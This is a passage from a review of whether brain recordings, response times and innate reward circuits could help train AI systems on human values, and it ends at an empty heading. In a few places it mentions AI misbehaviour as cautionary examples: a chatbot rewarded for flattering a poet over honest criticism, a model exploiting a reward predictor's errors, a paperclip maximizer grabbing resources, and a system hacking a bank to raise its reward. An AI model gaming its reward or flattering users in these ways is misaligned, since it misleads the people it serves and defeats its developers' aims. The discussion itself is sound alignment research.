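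Suppose the arm makes an optimal movement, which the computer labels "good", but a woman dislikes how fast it swings past her. Her brain activity might well show her dislike, but training would teach the decoder to ignore it as noise. A perfect decoder would reproduce the computer's labels and discard everything particular to her. NEURO-LOOP therefore doesn't test whether a system can learn a person's values. The noise experiment doesn't change this, because it shows that the arm benefits from information about which movements are good, which the computer already had.

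Brain signals also differ considerably between people. In the earlier paper, which covered 25 participants and two video games as well as the robot, decoders trained on some people transferred poorly to others. Adding a small sample of the new person's own data raised F1 by an average of 17% when decoders distinguished two grades of performance and 41% when they distinguished three. A practical system would therefore need a calibration session with each user, who could instead spend that time stating preferences.

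### Learning one person's preference

Two experiments come closer to value learning because their labels came from the participants. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, studied how close a robot arm should pass to a wine glass. The right distance depends on the person, since some people accept a narrow miss and others want more room. Thirteen people started the arm with a joystick and released the joystick when they expected a collision. A decoder learned to recognise an error-related potential from the half second of EEG after each release.

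The system then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer each person's preference. It gave each path the arm had taken a weight of

W = 1 − P(error-related potential),

so that a path counted for less if it seemed to have alarmed the person. The reward function was a sum of bell-shaped curves centred on the glass, and the algorithm adjusted their widths until the high-reward region covered the paths with high weights. It adapted to a person in fewer than five demonstrations. This worked although the decoder was far from perfect. Its accuracy was 83% when the researchers told it when to look, but 70% when it ran continuously as the arm moved.

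Here the robot did learn something that varied from person to person. But people had already revealed it by letting go of the joystick, and those releases were the decoder's training labels. A system using only the releases would have had the same information with less noise. EEG would matter most for people who cannot work a joystick, the users Batzianoulis and colleagues have in mind. For everyone else, it would add information only if it detected unease too slight to make them let go.

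In the other experiment, described in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from ten people as they looked at AI-generated images and rated each one as satisfactory or not. The best decoder predicted these ratings with 81% accuracy from two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the person pressed a button. That timing makes it less likely that the decoder was simply detecting finger movement.

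Participants rated every image twice, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any trial where the two ratings disagreed. This made the labels cleaner but removed the images that people were unsure about. An observer would most want evidence beyond the rating for those images, but the 81% figure doesn't apply to them.

In the second stage, an image model generated a picture and the decoder estimated whether the viewer was satisfied. If the estimate was negative, a language model criticised the picture, rewrote the prompt and had the image model try again. The share of pictures that people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3% to 28% with an older model, Stable Diffusion XL.

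Those are large gains, but Zhang and colleagues compared the final pictures only with the first drafts, so most of the improvement could have come from the language model's criticism. One prompt, for example, asked for seven ice cubes and three coins, which a model can count without EEG data. The researchers used the EEG only to decide when to stop revising. To find out whether it was good for that, they would need to compare their system with one that revised every picture a fixed number of times, or one that let the language model decide when to stop. The experiment also left the models unchanged, so the next user would start from the same first draft.

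### Fine-tuning on moral judgments

Robot movements and pictures are far removed from the values that alignment researchers are concerned with. A small team of these researchers tried something closer by training language models on brain scans of people making moral judgments. They hoped the scans would contain information about how people reach a judgment as well as the judgment itself.

The scans came from a public fMRI dataset recorded at MIT. Volunteers read short scenarios in which somebody did something harmful, impure or innocent, sometimes by accident, and then rated how moral it was from 1 to 4. The team used a version of the data that reduced each scan to 1,024 numbers, one for each brain region in a standard atlas. They took four language models from the BERT family, which are far smaller than current chatbots, and gave each an extra output layer to predict those numbers from the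 scenario's text. They also trained the models on ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral questions with agreed answers. The controls were the same models trained on ETHICS alone.

After about 450 training runs, the brain data had produced no consistent improvement. One model, BERT-large, did 2.5% better on the benchmark's standard questions and 1% better on its hard ones, but both differences were within the margin of error.

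The team also found that fine-tuning hadn't made activity inside the models match the volunteers' brain activity any better. This makes the negative result hard to interpret, because the experiment didn't test whether models that had become more brain-like would do better on ETHICS.

Even a positive result would have left the weak claim open. The volunteers' ratings are much cheaper to collect than their scans, so a model trained with the scans needs to outperform one trained with the ratings. The team planned that comparison and adapted their code to use the ratings, but did not run it. ETHICS is also a poor test of whether a model has learned a particular person's values, because the answers it counts as correct are those most people would give.

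No later experiment appears to have trained a model on brain activity from moral judgments. In 2026, Donoso still described signals from the brain regions involved in social cognition as an opportunity to explore. He cites successes with language, including studies that improved how models process meaning using brain data from only six or eight people, so a small sample can be enough. But people understand a sentence in much the same way, so data from a few of them can represent many, whereas their views on euthanasia differ more.

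### Donoso's proposal

In January 2026 Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, proposed adding brain recordings to the standard method for training chatbots. He calls the result reinforcement learning from human brain. People would rate a model's answers as they do now, but a device would record their brain activity while they read. The model would then learn to maximise the average of

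r(x,y) + αB(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. The first term is the reward predicted from people's ratings. The last one penalises the model for giving answers that its original version π_ref would have been unlikely to give. Both are already standard. The new part is B, a number derived from activity in areas such as the ventral striatum, vmPFC or OFC, and α sets how much it counts.

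For example, a man shows a chatbot a poem he has written. He rates an honest criticism at 0.7 and a flattering reply at 0.5, but the flattery produces a stronger signal in his ventral striatum, 0.6 against 0.1. With α = 0.2, the criticism scores higher, 0.72 to 0.62. With α = 0.6, the flattery scores higher, 0.86 to 0.76. The formula doesn't determine the right α, so whoever chooses it must decide how far the man's pleasure should override his stated opinion.

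Other parts of the proposal don't treat a brain signal as a reward. Donoso suggests weighting each rating by signs of the rater's confidence, so that a hesitant verdict would influence the model less than a firm one. Eye tracking could show which sentence a person was reading when the signal changed, which would help locate the part of a long answer that bothered them. These uses seem more promising in the near term because they need only the weak claim. They could also fail harmlessly, since a useless confidence signal would do little more than add noise to ratings developers already have.

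A chatbot produces far more answers during training than anyone could read in a scanner, so a second model would have to predict B for most of them. Donoso suggests starting with existing models that predict brain responses to text, pictures and sound. That would be cheap, but like the crowd forecasts, a predictor with no data from a particular person misses how she differs from everyone else. The chatbot might also learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

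Donoso presents the proposal as a framework for experiments and does not claim to have shown that it works. He argues that adding EEG to a rating session would cost little because the raters are already being paid, whereas fMRI would be more expensive and less comfortable. He also cites the experiment by Zhang and colleagues as possible early evidence, but it is weak evidence for this proposal because their system never trained a model on the brain signal.

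### An untested comparison

In discussions of neurotechnology, alignment researchers have suggested a cheaper approach. Developers could collect coarse signs of fear or disgust from many people at once, using simple EEG headsets or the skin sensors in smartwatches. They could then compare the signals with AI feedback, a common technique in which one model rates another's answers in place of a human. The bodily signals would be cruder, but they would come from actual people and might be harder to fake.

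Existing equipment is good enough to try this, but nobody appears to have done so. The robot-arm studies compared brain signals with handwritten rewards, and Santaniello and colleagues list comparisons with other kinds of human feedback as future work. A fair test would train one copy of a model on AI feedback, one on bodily signals and one on both, then ask the same people which copy's answers they prefer after some thought. The copy trained on both matters most for the weak claim, because it would show whether the signals add anything to what an AI model can already guess. Running the test with both watches and EEG would also show whether EEG improves the results enough to justify wearing electrodes.

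## How much brain data is worth compared with ordinary labels

*How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow, 2026) gives some idea of how such comparisons might turn out. It develops a theory to calculate how many ordinary labels a set of brain recordings could replace. A label is the right answer for one training example, such as a person's rating of a photo.

### The exchange rate

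Suppose a company wants a model that predicts how much people like a photo. Lewis and colleagues describe the situation with four quantities:

- the input x, a photo written as d independent random numbers
- the brain features Aᵀx + noise, which are k weighted sums of those numbers, with k much smaller than d
- the recording, a further set of weighted sums of the brain features, with more noise from the instrument
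- the label y = β·x + noise, where β is the list of weights the company wants to learn and the noise has variance σ².

The company has recordings only during training. Afterwards, the model must predict ratings from photos alone.

The misalignment m is the length of the part of β that depends on features the recorded activity doesn't respond to. Since β has length 1, m² is the share of the predictable variation in ratings that the recordings don't track. This share is 0.25% when m = 0.05 and 25% when m = 0.5. The recordings might miss a feature because the brain doesn't respond to it or because the instrument can't detect the response.

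Learning has two stages. The first predicts the recordings from the photos using only k features, which shows roughly which aspects of a photo drive the recorded activity. The second fits β to the labels by minimising

average squared error + λ × (length of the part of β outside the brain features)².

With λ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and with a very large λ the model can use only the brain features.

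The exchange rate ρ is the number of labels that each brain sample replaces. If the company has n brain samples and a very large number of labels,

ρ ≈ (d − k)/d × σ² / (nm²/(d − k) + δ),

where δ depends mainly on how noisy the recorded features are. The recordings as a whole are worth v = ρn labels. As n grows, v approaches a ceiling of

v = σ²(d − k)²/(d·m²).

Lewis and colleagues use d = 4096, for a 64-by-64 image, and k = 410. If we set σ² = 1 for illustration, half the variation in ratings is noise and the ceiling is 3,317/m². That is about 1.33 million labels at m = 0.05 and 13,300 at m = 0.5, so a tenfold increase in misalignment reduces the value of unlimited brain data by a factor of 100.

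Even if brain data could replace 1.33 million labels, that may not matter to a developer who has plenty. It would reduce labelling by about 13% for a company that would otherwise use 10 million labels, and by about 1% for one that would use 100 million.

The lower ceiling also overstates what brain data adds, because the comparison is with a regression that has no penalty. By the same reasoning, ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks every weight towards zero, is worth σ²d labels, or 4,096 here. The company could therefore get nearly a third of the 13,300 without any brain data. Lewis and colleagues find that even completely misaligned recordings help a little, and suggest that this may explain some of the gains in earlier experiments.

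### What the brain ignores

The benefit comes from inputs that the recorded activity doesn't respond to. Ordinary regression has to estimate 4,096 weights, and noise in the labels adds error to each. The recordings show that 3,686 directions in the space of photos hardly matter, so the model can stop fitting noise there. It still has to learn from labels how much the other 410 matter. With unlimited data, the recordings are worth nothing on test photos that differ only in features the brain responds to, but on photos that differ only in features it ignores, they are worth about 11% more than the overall ceiling.

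If the highest-rated photos in the training set happen to have a small watermark, a model trained on ratings alone might learn to score watermarked photos highly. If the recordings show no response to the watermark, the second stage discourages this, and the model will do better on new photos where the coincidence doesn't hold.

The same mechanism could be harmful when a system learns values. In the earlier example, a woman wants a coat but refuses to buy it because of how the factory treats its workers. If the recordings track only how much she wants the coat, they will push the model towards ignoring the workers' treatment. Her refusals can correct this if the developer lowers λ as they accumulate. If λ stays fixed, the error eventually stops falling and ends up higher than it would be without brain data.

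### Scanning costs

Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, estimated the cost of recording from published prices. An hour costs about $263 for EEG, $935 for fMRI with a standard scanner and $1,093 with a more powerful one. Lewis and colleagues assume one image every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, so each fMRI sample costs about 52 cents. Putting these figures into the formula for ρ, with σ² = 1 and δ = 0.5 for illustration, gives the following:

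| fMRI scanning | Cost | Labels replaced at m = 0.05 | Labels replaced at m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $9,350 | 32,000 (30¢ each) | 9,400 ($1 each) |
| 100 hours | $93,500 | 260,000 (36¢ each) | 12,700 ($7 each) |
| 1,000 hours | $935,000 | 941,000 (99¢ each) | 13,200 ($71 each) |

At m = 0.5, the first ten hours provide most of the benefit, and further scanning is mostly a waste of money.

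For a company with a large budget, Lewis and colleagues show that brain data is worth buying only if

(cost of a label / cost of a brain sample) × (d − k)/d × σ²/δ > 1.

With the same illustrative values, a brain sample must cost less than 1.8 labels, so scanning saves money only if a label costs more than 29 cents. If labels cost a dollar each, the best plan at m = 0.5 is about three and a half hours of scanning, which saves roughly $2,800. At m = 0.05, it is about 350 hours, which saves roughly $284,000. These amounts do not grow with the size of the project. In the researchers' simulation, which they designed to favour brain data, it is best to buy no brain data once a brain sample costs 20 times as much as a label.

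These results come from a linear model, but brains and ratings are not linear. Lewis and colleagues checked their formulas only on small simulated systems with eight input dimensions. The dollar figures therefore help identify which factors matter, but they are not reliable enough for planning a budget.

### Applying the model to values

Lewis and colleagues don't discuss human values, so applying their model to values is an inference. Some of the changes this involves make brain data look worse. A moral dilemma might take thirty seconds to consider, compared with two for a photo. A scanner would then collect 120 samples an hour at about $7.80 each, and scanning would be worth the money only if a label cost more than $4.30. A carefully considered judgment might well cost that much, but a quick rating wouldn't.

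The misalignment is also unknown. Measuring it would require knowing what people value, which is what the recordings are supposed to reveal. The coat example suggests that m could be large for moral choices if the recordings come only from the OFC.

In the model, β can eventually be learned from enough labels, so recordings can only make learning faster or cheaper. Choices may leave a person's values uncertain however many we observe. If valuing cake and acting on impulse predict the same choices, we could not tell which explains the behaviour of the man in the canteen by watching him choose more lunches. A recording that separated the two explanations would be worth more than any number of additional choices, so there would be no finite exchange rate. Resolving ambiguities that more behaviour cannot remove is therefore a much stronger reason to use brain data in value learning than saving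 money on labels.

### Cognitive dark matter

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) makes a related argument about AI training in general. The title refers to brain functions that shape behaviour but are "hard to infer from behavior alone", such as monitoring one's own mistakes, switching strategies and understanding other people's feelings. AI systems may learn these functions poorly because they learn mostly from what people write and do. Neural data should therefore help most with the functions that are hardest to infer from behaviour.

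Mineault and colleagues examined 21 datasets of intensive human brain recordings and found that they mainly covered vision and language, which AI systems have largely mastered. Neuroscientists study other brain functions too, but usually in small, short experiments built around a single hypothesis. Mineault and colleagues propose collecting about 500 hours of recordings for these neglected functions before deciding whether to collect far more. At $935 an hour, the scanning would cost about $470,000, which a large AI company could afford.

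Valuation fits their description only in part. Their table of abilities puts decision-making and reward mechanisms in the middle tier, where AI has made some progress, and motivational drives in the bottom tier, which researchers have rarely explored. But liking for ordinary goods is hardly hidden, since people reveal it whenever they choose a snack. In the snack experiment, participants' ratings predicted their choices far better than brain scans did.

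The planner, the process that turns values into behaviour, fits the description better. Whether the man took the cake on impulse depends on his inhibitory control, and whether he noticed his mistake depends on his self-monitoring. Both abilities are among, or close to, those that Mineault and colleagues want to map, so the datasets they propose might help value learning even if nobody designed them to measure value. But a function that is hard to detect in behaviour may also be hard to detect in brain recordings. The argument shows where new evidence would be most valuable, but not that brain recordings can supply it.

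The proposed datasets also have a different purpose, which is to make AI systems more capable and their failures easier to anticipate. For that, it may be enough to learn how people in general notice mistakes, but a system that acts for one woman needs to know when she is making one. Banville and colleagues found that image decoding kept improving as they added recordings, with no plateau, but that adding people helped little. In the largest EEG dataset, going from 24 people to 48 made no significant difference. If that holds for valuation too, developers could not easily make up for a short session with one person by scanning many others.

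### Response times

Mineault and colleagues also recommend cheaper evidence about how people think, such as eye-tracking and asking people to think aloud. The cheapest such evidence is the time someone takes to choose, which any computer can record while collecting choices. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) calls it "essentially free to collect".

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a version of the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions. A person gathers noisy evidence for two options until the total reaches a barrier at +a or −a, and then chooses. The evidence drifts at a rate u, which is the difference in value between the options. The chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

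P = 1/(1 + exp(−2au)) and T = (a/u) × tanh(au).

Suppose a = 1, and a woman's u is 2 for crisps over nuts and 3 for crisps over liquorice. She picks crisps 98.2% of the time against nuts and 99.8% against liquorice, so an observer would need hundreds of choices to tell the two preferences apart. But her decisions take an average of 0.48 seconds against nuts and 0.33 seconds against liquorice. If each choice is scored +1 for crisps and −1 for the alternative, the average score divided by the average time equals u/a, which is 2 for nuts and 3 for liquorice.

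Response times could therefore show how strong a preference is, which a ranking of someone's choices does not. An assistant needs to know this to decide whether to give up a guaranteed week in Leeds for a chance of a week in Rome. In simulations based on three datasets of real choices, Li and colleagues found that adding response times made it easier to identify a person's favourite option. Response times helped mainly when preferences were strong, because weak preferences can already be recognised from inconsistent choices.

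Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) tested a similar idea in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, on people choosing between rewards at different times. They fitted a model to 100 choices per person, along with the response times, and used it to predict another 40. It got 6% of those wrong and did better than a model fitted to choices alone. Including response times also changed the conclusions about what people wanted, because it raised their estimated discount factors and so made them look more patient.

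The results are worse for chatbot training. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, developed a method that assumes only that a given person answers faster when their preference is stronger. With simulated response times, it matched the standard method using 61–83% of the data. They then tried it on a real dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, with four people judging each pair:

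| Evidence about strength of preference | Result on a separate test of reward models |
|---|---|
| Response time | No useful signal |
| The worker's own report of a slight or clear preference | +0.6 points, not significant |
| Agreement among the four workers | +3.0 points |

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because workers also had to fill in categories and justifications, which took time unrelated to the strength of their preferences. A simpler rating task might work better. The table's results for finer ratings are also discouraging, though this dataset offered only two levels of strength. Agreement between workers worked best, and matched the standard method's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. But it measures what people have in common, so it would not help a system learn how one person differs from the others.

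A quick choice can also be misleading in the cases where value learning most needs help. If the man in the canteen grabs the cake at once, his speed could mean that he strongly prefers it, as the drift-diffusion model suggests, or that he acted on instinct without deliberating, which economists also infer from fast responses. If he acted on impulse, the model would overestimate his preference, and more recordings of his reaction time would only strengthen the apparent evidence for it.

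### Eye movements and skin conductance

Eye movements could help correct some of these mistakes. Echenique and colleagues describe a version of the drift-diffusion model in which the drift depends on which option a person is looking at. If the man looked only at the cake because it was at the front of the counter, his choice would be weaker evidence that he prefers it to the salad behind. Li and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking to filter out response times from people who weren't paying attention.

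Skin conductance is less specific, because it rises with arousal whether the cause is pleasant or unpleasant. It could show that an answer mattered to someone, but not whether they liked it. It might still be useful alongside a rating, which would show whether they did.

These signals raise the standard that neural data has to meet. In an experiment that compares choices alone with choices plus fMRI, any information that response times could have provided would be counted as a benefit of fMRI. A fairer baseline would also include response times, eye movements and a well-designed rating scale. The canteen example suggests a good test, because an impulsive choice and a strong preference can be equally fast. If a brain signal could distinguish them when the man's gaze could not, that would be good evidence for the weak claim.

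### Whether there is time

Neurotechnology is improving, but much more slowly than AI. Mineault and colleagues mention new magnetic sensors, functional ultrasound and fine probes that record single neurons in people, but Neuralink's pivotal trial has only just been approved. Even if the technology goes well, developers are unlikely to have implants recording valuation in large numbers of healthy people within a few years.

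Some forecasters expect AI to change sooner than that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

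The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer. Their forecast could move again, since it moved this far after one report. Their simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical of short timelines.

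If the earlier dates are right, only existing equipment matters. One scanner running 40 hours a week could collect 500 hours of recordings in about three months, so scanning time alone would not rule out a useful experiment in 2027. Recruiting participants, designing tasks and calibrating the link function would probably take longer. More capable AI could speed up the design and analysis, and might extract more information from existing recordings. But participants would still have to be scanned, and the blood-flow response that the scanners measure would be just as slow.

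Developers could start recording response times almost immediately and could run small fMRI or EEG studies of impulsive choices at the same time. Large datasets and new implants make sense mainly if AI progress is slower than Lifland and colleagues expect, or if companies and governments agree to the pause they recommend.

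## Inferring the innate reward system instead of adult values

The recordings discussed so far measure adults who already have values. Some researchers would rather study the innate reward functions from which those values develop. For example, a father who wants his daughter to be able to swim must have learned that goal, because genes don't specify it. But he presumably learned it because something innate made him care about his child. A developer who understood such innate rewards could build similar ones into an AI system and let it develop its own values.

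This research would not reveal whether a particular woman should move to Leeds, but it might help with niplav's objection that the hard part of alignment is getting an AI system's thinking to aim at anything, because rewards shape a system's goals as well as its knowledge. It also offers a different version of the strong claim. Even if no part of an adult's brain holds a clean representation of their values, some part might hold the "generators of values" that *Neuroscience and Alignment* hopes for.

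### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, is a leading proponent of this approach. In *Two subsystems* (2026), he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are random early in life and become useful only through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genome specifies. It controls some reactions directly and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. On this account, people learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their similar learning algorithms receive different rewards.

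Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird is diving at them. The genome cannot connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns from experience and nothing determines in advance which of its neurons will respond to birds. Byrnes argues that the steering subsystem therefore needs its own visual system, the superior colliculus.

For the same reason, he thinks the learned circuits of the adult brain are the wrong place to look for the source of human values. They contain billions or trillions of unlabelled connections, while the rules that trained them should be much simpler. Similarly, someone who wanted to know what a chess program had learned to aim for would do better to read the few lines of code that define a win than the millions of numbers it learned.

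Most of the value signals in earlier sections come from areas that Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem, including the OFC, vmPFC, ventral striatum and amygdala. If he is right, those signals reflect what someone has learned to want or expect, and only indirectly reflect the rewards that drove that learning.

It is hard to explain how fixed circuits could reward anything abstract. A woman who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires will feel ashamed, but her hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, describes Byrnes's proposed solution, a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal to laugh. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the others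 weaken.

Babies laugh at being tickled, which combines a mild sign of danger with overall safety. As a child grows up, her laughter assessor can learn to recognise the same combination in more abstract situations, such as a joke about her teacher, without the genome having to specify what a teacher is.

Some evidence fits this picture. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so a brain can have many separate training signals. A 2023 study of mice found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types, as we would expect if evolution had built many specific rules into them. But these areas also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types anyway. The essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Byrnes's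 2026 preprint on how compassion, friendship and the sense of justice might work, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is subtitled "a sketch".

### What innate rewards are like

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* is a research roadmap as well as a review, and it lists several ways in which the brain's reward function differs from the ones researchers usually assume:

- It is internal. A monkey's brain has to turn the juice into a reward.
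- It has many parts, including food, water, sleep, sex, parental care, affection and social recognition.
- Many of its parts are homeostatic, so a reward shrinks as the animal gets more of it and can even become unpleasant.
- It changes with age and social setting.

Homeostatic rewards are easy to misread from behaviour. Suppose the ideal amount of water in a woman's body is w\*, and a drink takes her from w to w + x. A simple homeostatic reward is how much closer the drink brings her to the ideal:

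r = |w\* − w| − |w\* − (w + x)|.

If w\* is 10, a drink of 2 units has a reward of 2 when she starts at 7, 0 when she starts at 9 and −2 when she starts at 11. An observer who recorded only her drinks might think her tastes were inconsistent, but one who also knew how thirsty she was could explain all three rewards with one fixed rule. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore handle homeostatic rewards, as long as the state s includes the condition of her body.

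The roadmap suggests that homeostatic drives could also make AI systems safer. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. A system that got less reward from each extra paperclip would have less reason to do this. However, it might still seize the world's steel to guard against a future shortage, just as someone who has drunk enough may still want to own a well.

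### How a songbird acquires a standard

Nobody is born wanting to play a Bach concerto well, so some rewards must depend on learned standards. Songbirds are the best-understood example. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises until he can reproduce it. He usually gets no outside reward for this, so his brain has to evaluate his singing.

Researchers test this by playing a distorting sound over some of a bird's syllables as he sings. Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025) summarise the results in adult birds. Dopamine neurons that project to Area X, a brain region involved in song learning, became less active after distorted syllables and more active after undistorted ones. Activating these neurons' endings whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch led him to sing it higher, so the signal changes behaviour as a reward should. It also matters for learning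 the original song, since young finches with depleted dopamine in Area X copy their tutors poorly, according to the review *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*.

The neurons compare each syllable with the bird's recent performance as well as with the tutor's song. In an experiment described in the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017), researchers distorted one syllable half the time and another only 20% of the time. The neurons responded more strongly to undistorted versions of the first syllable than to undistorted versions of the second. If an undistorted syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first and 0.8 from the second. The prediction errors for undistorted versions are then +0.5 and +0.2, which matches the order of the responses.

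A bird might dislike a burst of noise whatever song he has memorised, so these experiments alone do not show that he is comparing himself with his tutor. *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds encodes performance* (Achiro, Shen and Bottjer, 2017) provides more direct evidence. In young finches, the firing of some neurons during singing varied with how closely each sound resembled the tutor's syllables. The comparison probably involves a cortex-like area called AIV, which projects to the brain's dopamine centre. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues, 2014) reports that damage to AIV impaired song learning, and that AIV neurons responded to disruptive sounds while a bird was singing but not while he was silent.

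Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, modelled how a bird's memory of his tutor's song could become a score for his own singing. Their simulated circuit receives the sounds the bird hears, along with timing signals from an area that helps to produce song. As the bird listens to his tutor, the circuit learns to cancel the sound expected at each moment, until the tutor's song produces little activity. When the bird sings, the circuit also cancels sounds that match the tutor's, but a mismatch makes its output neurons fire. They tried four versions of the circuit, and one that learned through inhibitory neurons best matched recordings from adult finches. That version's error signal was good enough to train a simple reinforcement learning agent to copy a tutor's song.

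The roadmap suggests that people might acquire aesthetic and cultural values in a similar way, with the cortex learning a standard from others and dopamine neurons rewarding progress towards it. This is plausible but speculative. Learning to sing involves copying a single model, with an obvious measure of success, whereas learning about fairness involves a child hearing conflicting advice and seeing people ignore it.

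If the analogy holds, it also limits what researchers can learn from innate rewards. Two finches with the same innate rule but different tutors will aim for different songs, so a researcher who fully understood the rule still wouldn't know which song either bird was trying to sing. That information is in learned memory, which Byrnes proposes to avoid.

Even in songbirds, dopamine is hard to interpret. According to the Asterisk essay, the error signals are strong when a bird practises alone, but his brain suppresses them when he sings to a mate. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (Xiao and Roberts, 2026) found that as a song matures, bursts of dopamine shift towards its beginning. A burst that comes before most of the notes can't be a score for them, but it may reflect an expectation of singing well, much as the dopamine response in Schultz's monkeys moved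 from the juice to the tone that predicted it. When Xiao and Roberts blocked dopamine at the start of songs, adult birds' singing gradually and severely deteriorated.

### Three routes to the reward function

The roadmap proposes three ways to work out the brain's reward function. One is to trace the circuits that compute rewards, starting with the inputs to dopamine areas. Another is to work backwards from prediction errors, which also requires knowing state values. The third is to apply inverse reinforcement learning to brain data as well as behaviour.

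Tracing circuits seems the most promising, because it could avoid some of the ambiguities that affect the other two. A woman who loves coffee and a perverse planner who loathes it can behave identically, but a circuit's effect on learning might reveal the difference. If activating a circuit makes an animal repeat whatever it just did, as with the finches' high notes, the circuit is delivering a reward rather than a punishment. Researchers who knew everything the circuit responded to would have the reward function, so they would not need to choose among the functions that fit the same behaviour.

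The work would have to start with animals. The roadmap recommends flies and mice, since researchers have far better tools for mapping their brains, and suggests combining circuit maps with large genetic studies. The human hypothalamus is so small that it is hard to image with fMRI, as a researcher explains in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Understanding control instinctive behaviour*. EEG and fNIRS would be even less useful at that depth. One team has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that drive isolated animals to seek company, but studying mice can't show how people come to feel loyalty or remorse.

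The roadmap points out that most studies of human rewards isolate a single mechanism with a gambling task or something similar, which reveals little about affection or parental care. It recommends studying natural decisions in which these rewards matter. But the inference methods it reviews work only in small, simple environments, which rules out situations like a parent spending an afternoon with a toddler.

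### Comparing brains with artificial networks

The roadmap also describes a way to infer the brain's loss functions, which measure how badly a learning system is doing at its task. Researchers train artificial networks on different objectives, such as naming objects or predicting the next word. They then present the same pictures or speech to brains and networks, and measure how well each network's activity predicts the brain's. If networks trained on one objective consistently predicted brain activity best, the brain might be learning from a similar objective.

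So far, this method has not identified the right objective. As of 2024, scores on nine visual datasets from BrainScore, a project that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain, had been flat for six years. Artificial vision improved greatly over that period, so building more capable networks was not enough to make them more brain-like.

The networks may be too similar, and the scores are noisy enough that small changes in the method can reorder the rankings. The scores also fail to distinguish between networks trained on very different objectives. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains can't have learned language by translating German.

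This is another identifiability problem, and it arises even for vision and language, which researchers have studied intensively. The roadmap suggests choosing stimuli on which rival networks disagree and testing a much wider range of objectives. Even if that worked, it might only show how the cortex learns to recognise faces, not why a parent cares about one face more than others.

### Mammalian values and internal teachers

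Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed in 2017 that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) divide them slightly differently in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*. The first part is the reward systems that all mammals share, which they list as play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. The second is the behaviour that humans have developed from these systems, such as storytelling and giving gifts. The third is the conclusions that people have reached by thinking about their values and that they pass on through culture.

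They suggest giving an AI system this structure as a starting point for value learning, so that it needs fewer examples. In the joint likelihood, this would provide a better prior over reward functions. The prior would help rule out the perverse coffee-hater, but it wouldn't help explain the unused gym membership. Sarma and colleagues add that much of the relevant psychology may not replicate, and they started a project to choose studies worth repeating.

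*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes a stronger case for copying the rewards themselves. It accepts that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules, but argues that they have barely explored which training signals to use. Evolution has given brains many specific signals that train animals, within one lifetime, to do what they need to do. If researchers could work out which of these signals make people want to help each other, they might be able to design similar ones for AI.

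Byrnes doubts that developers will do this without encouragement, because a system can be intelligent without human social instincts. He describes high-functioning sociopaths who can answer questions about ethics correctly but have no motivation to act on the answers. Made-up rewards are also easier to program. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can reward it for increasing a bank balance. This works well until the system learns to increase the balance by hacking the bank.

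This is the best argument for studying innate rewards, because a system that can describe what people want, as language models largely can, won't necessarily pursue it.

### Objections and replies

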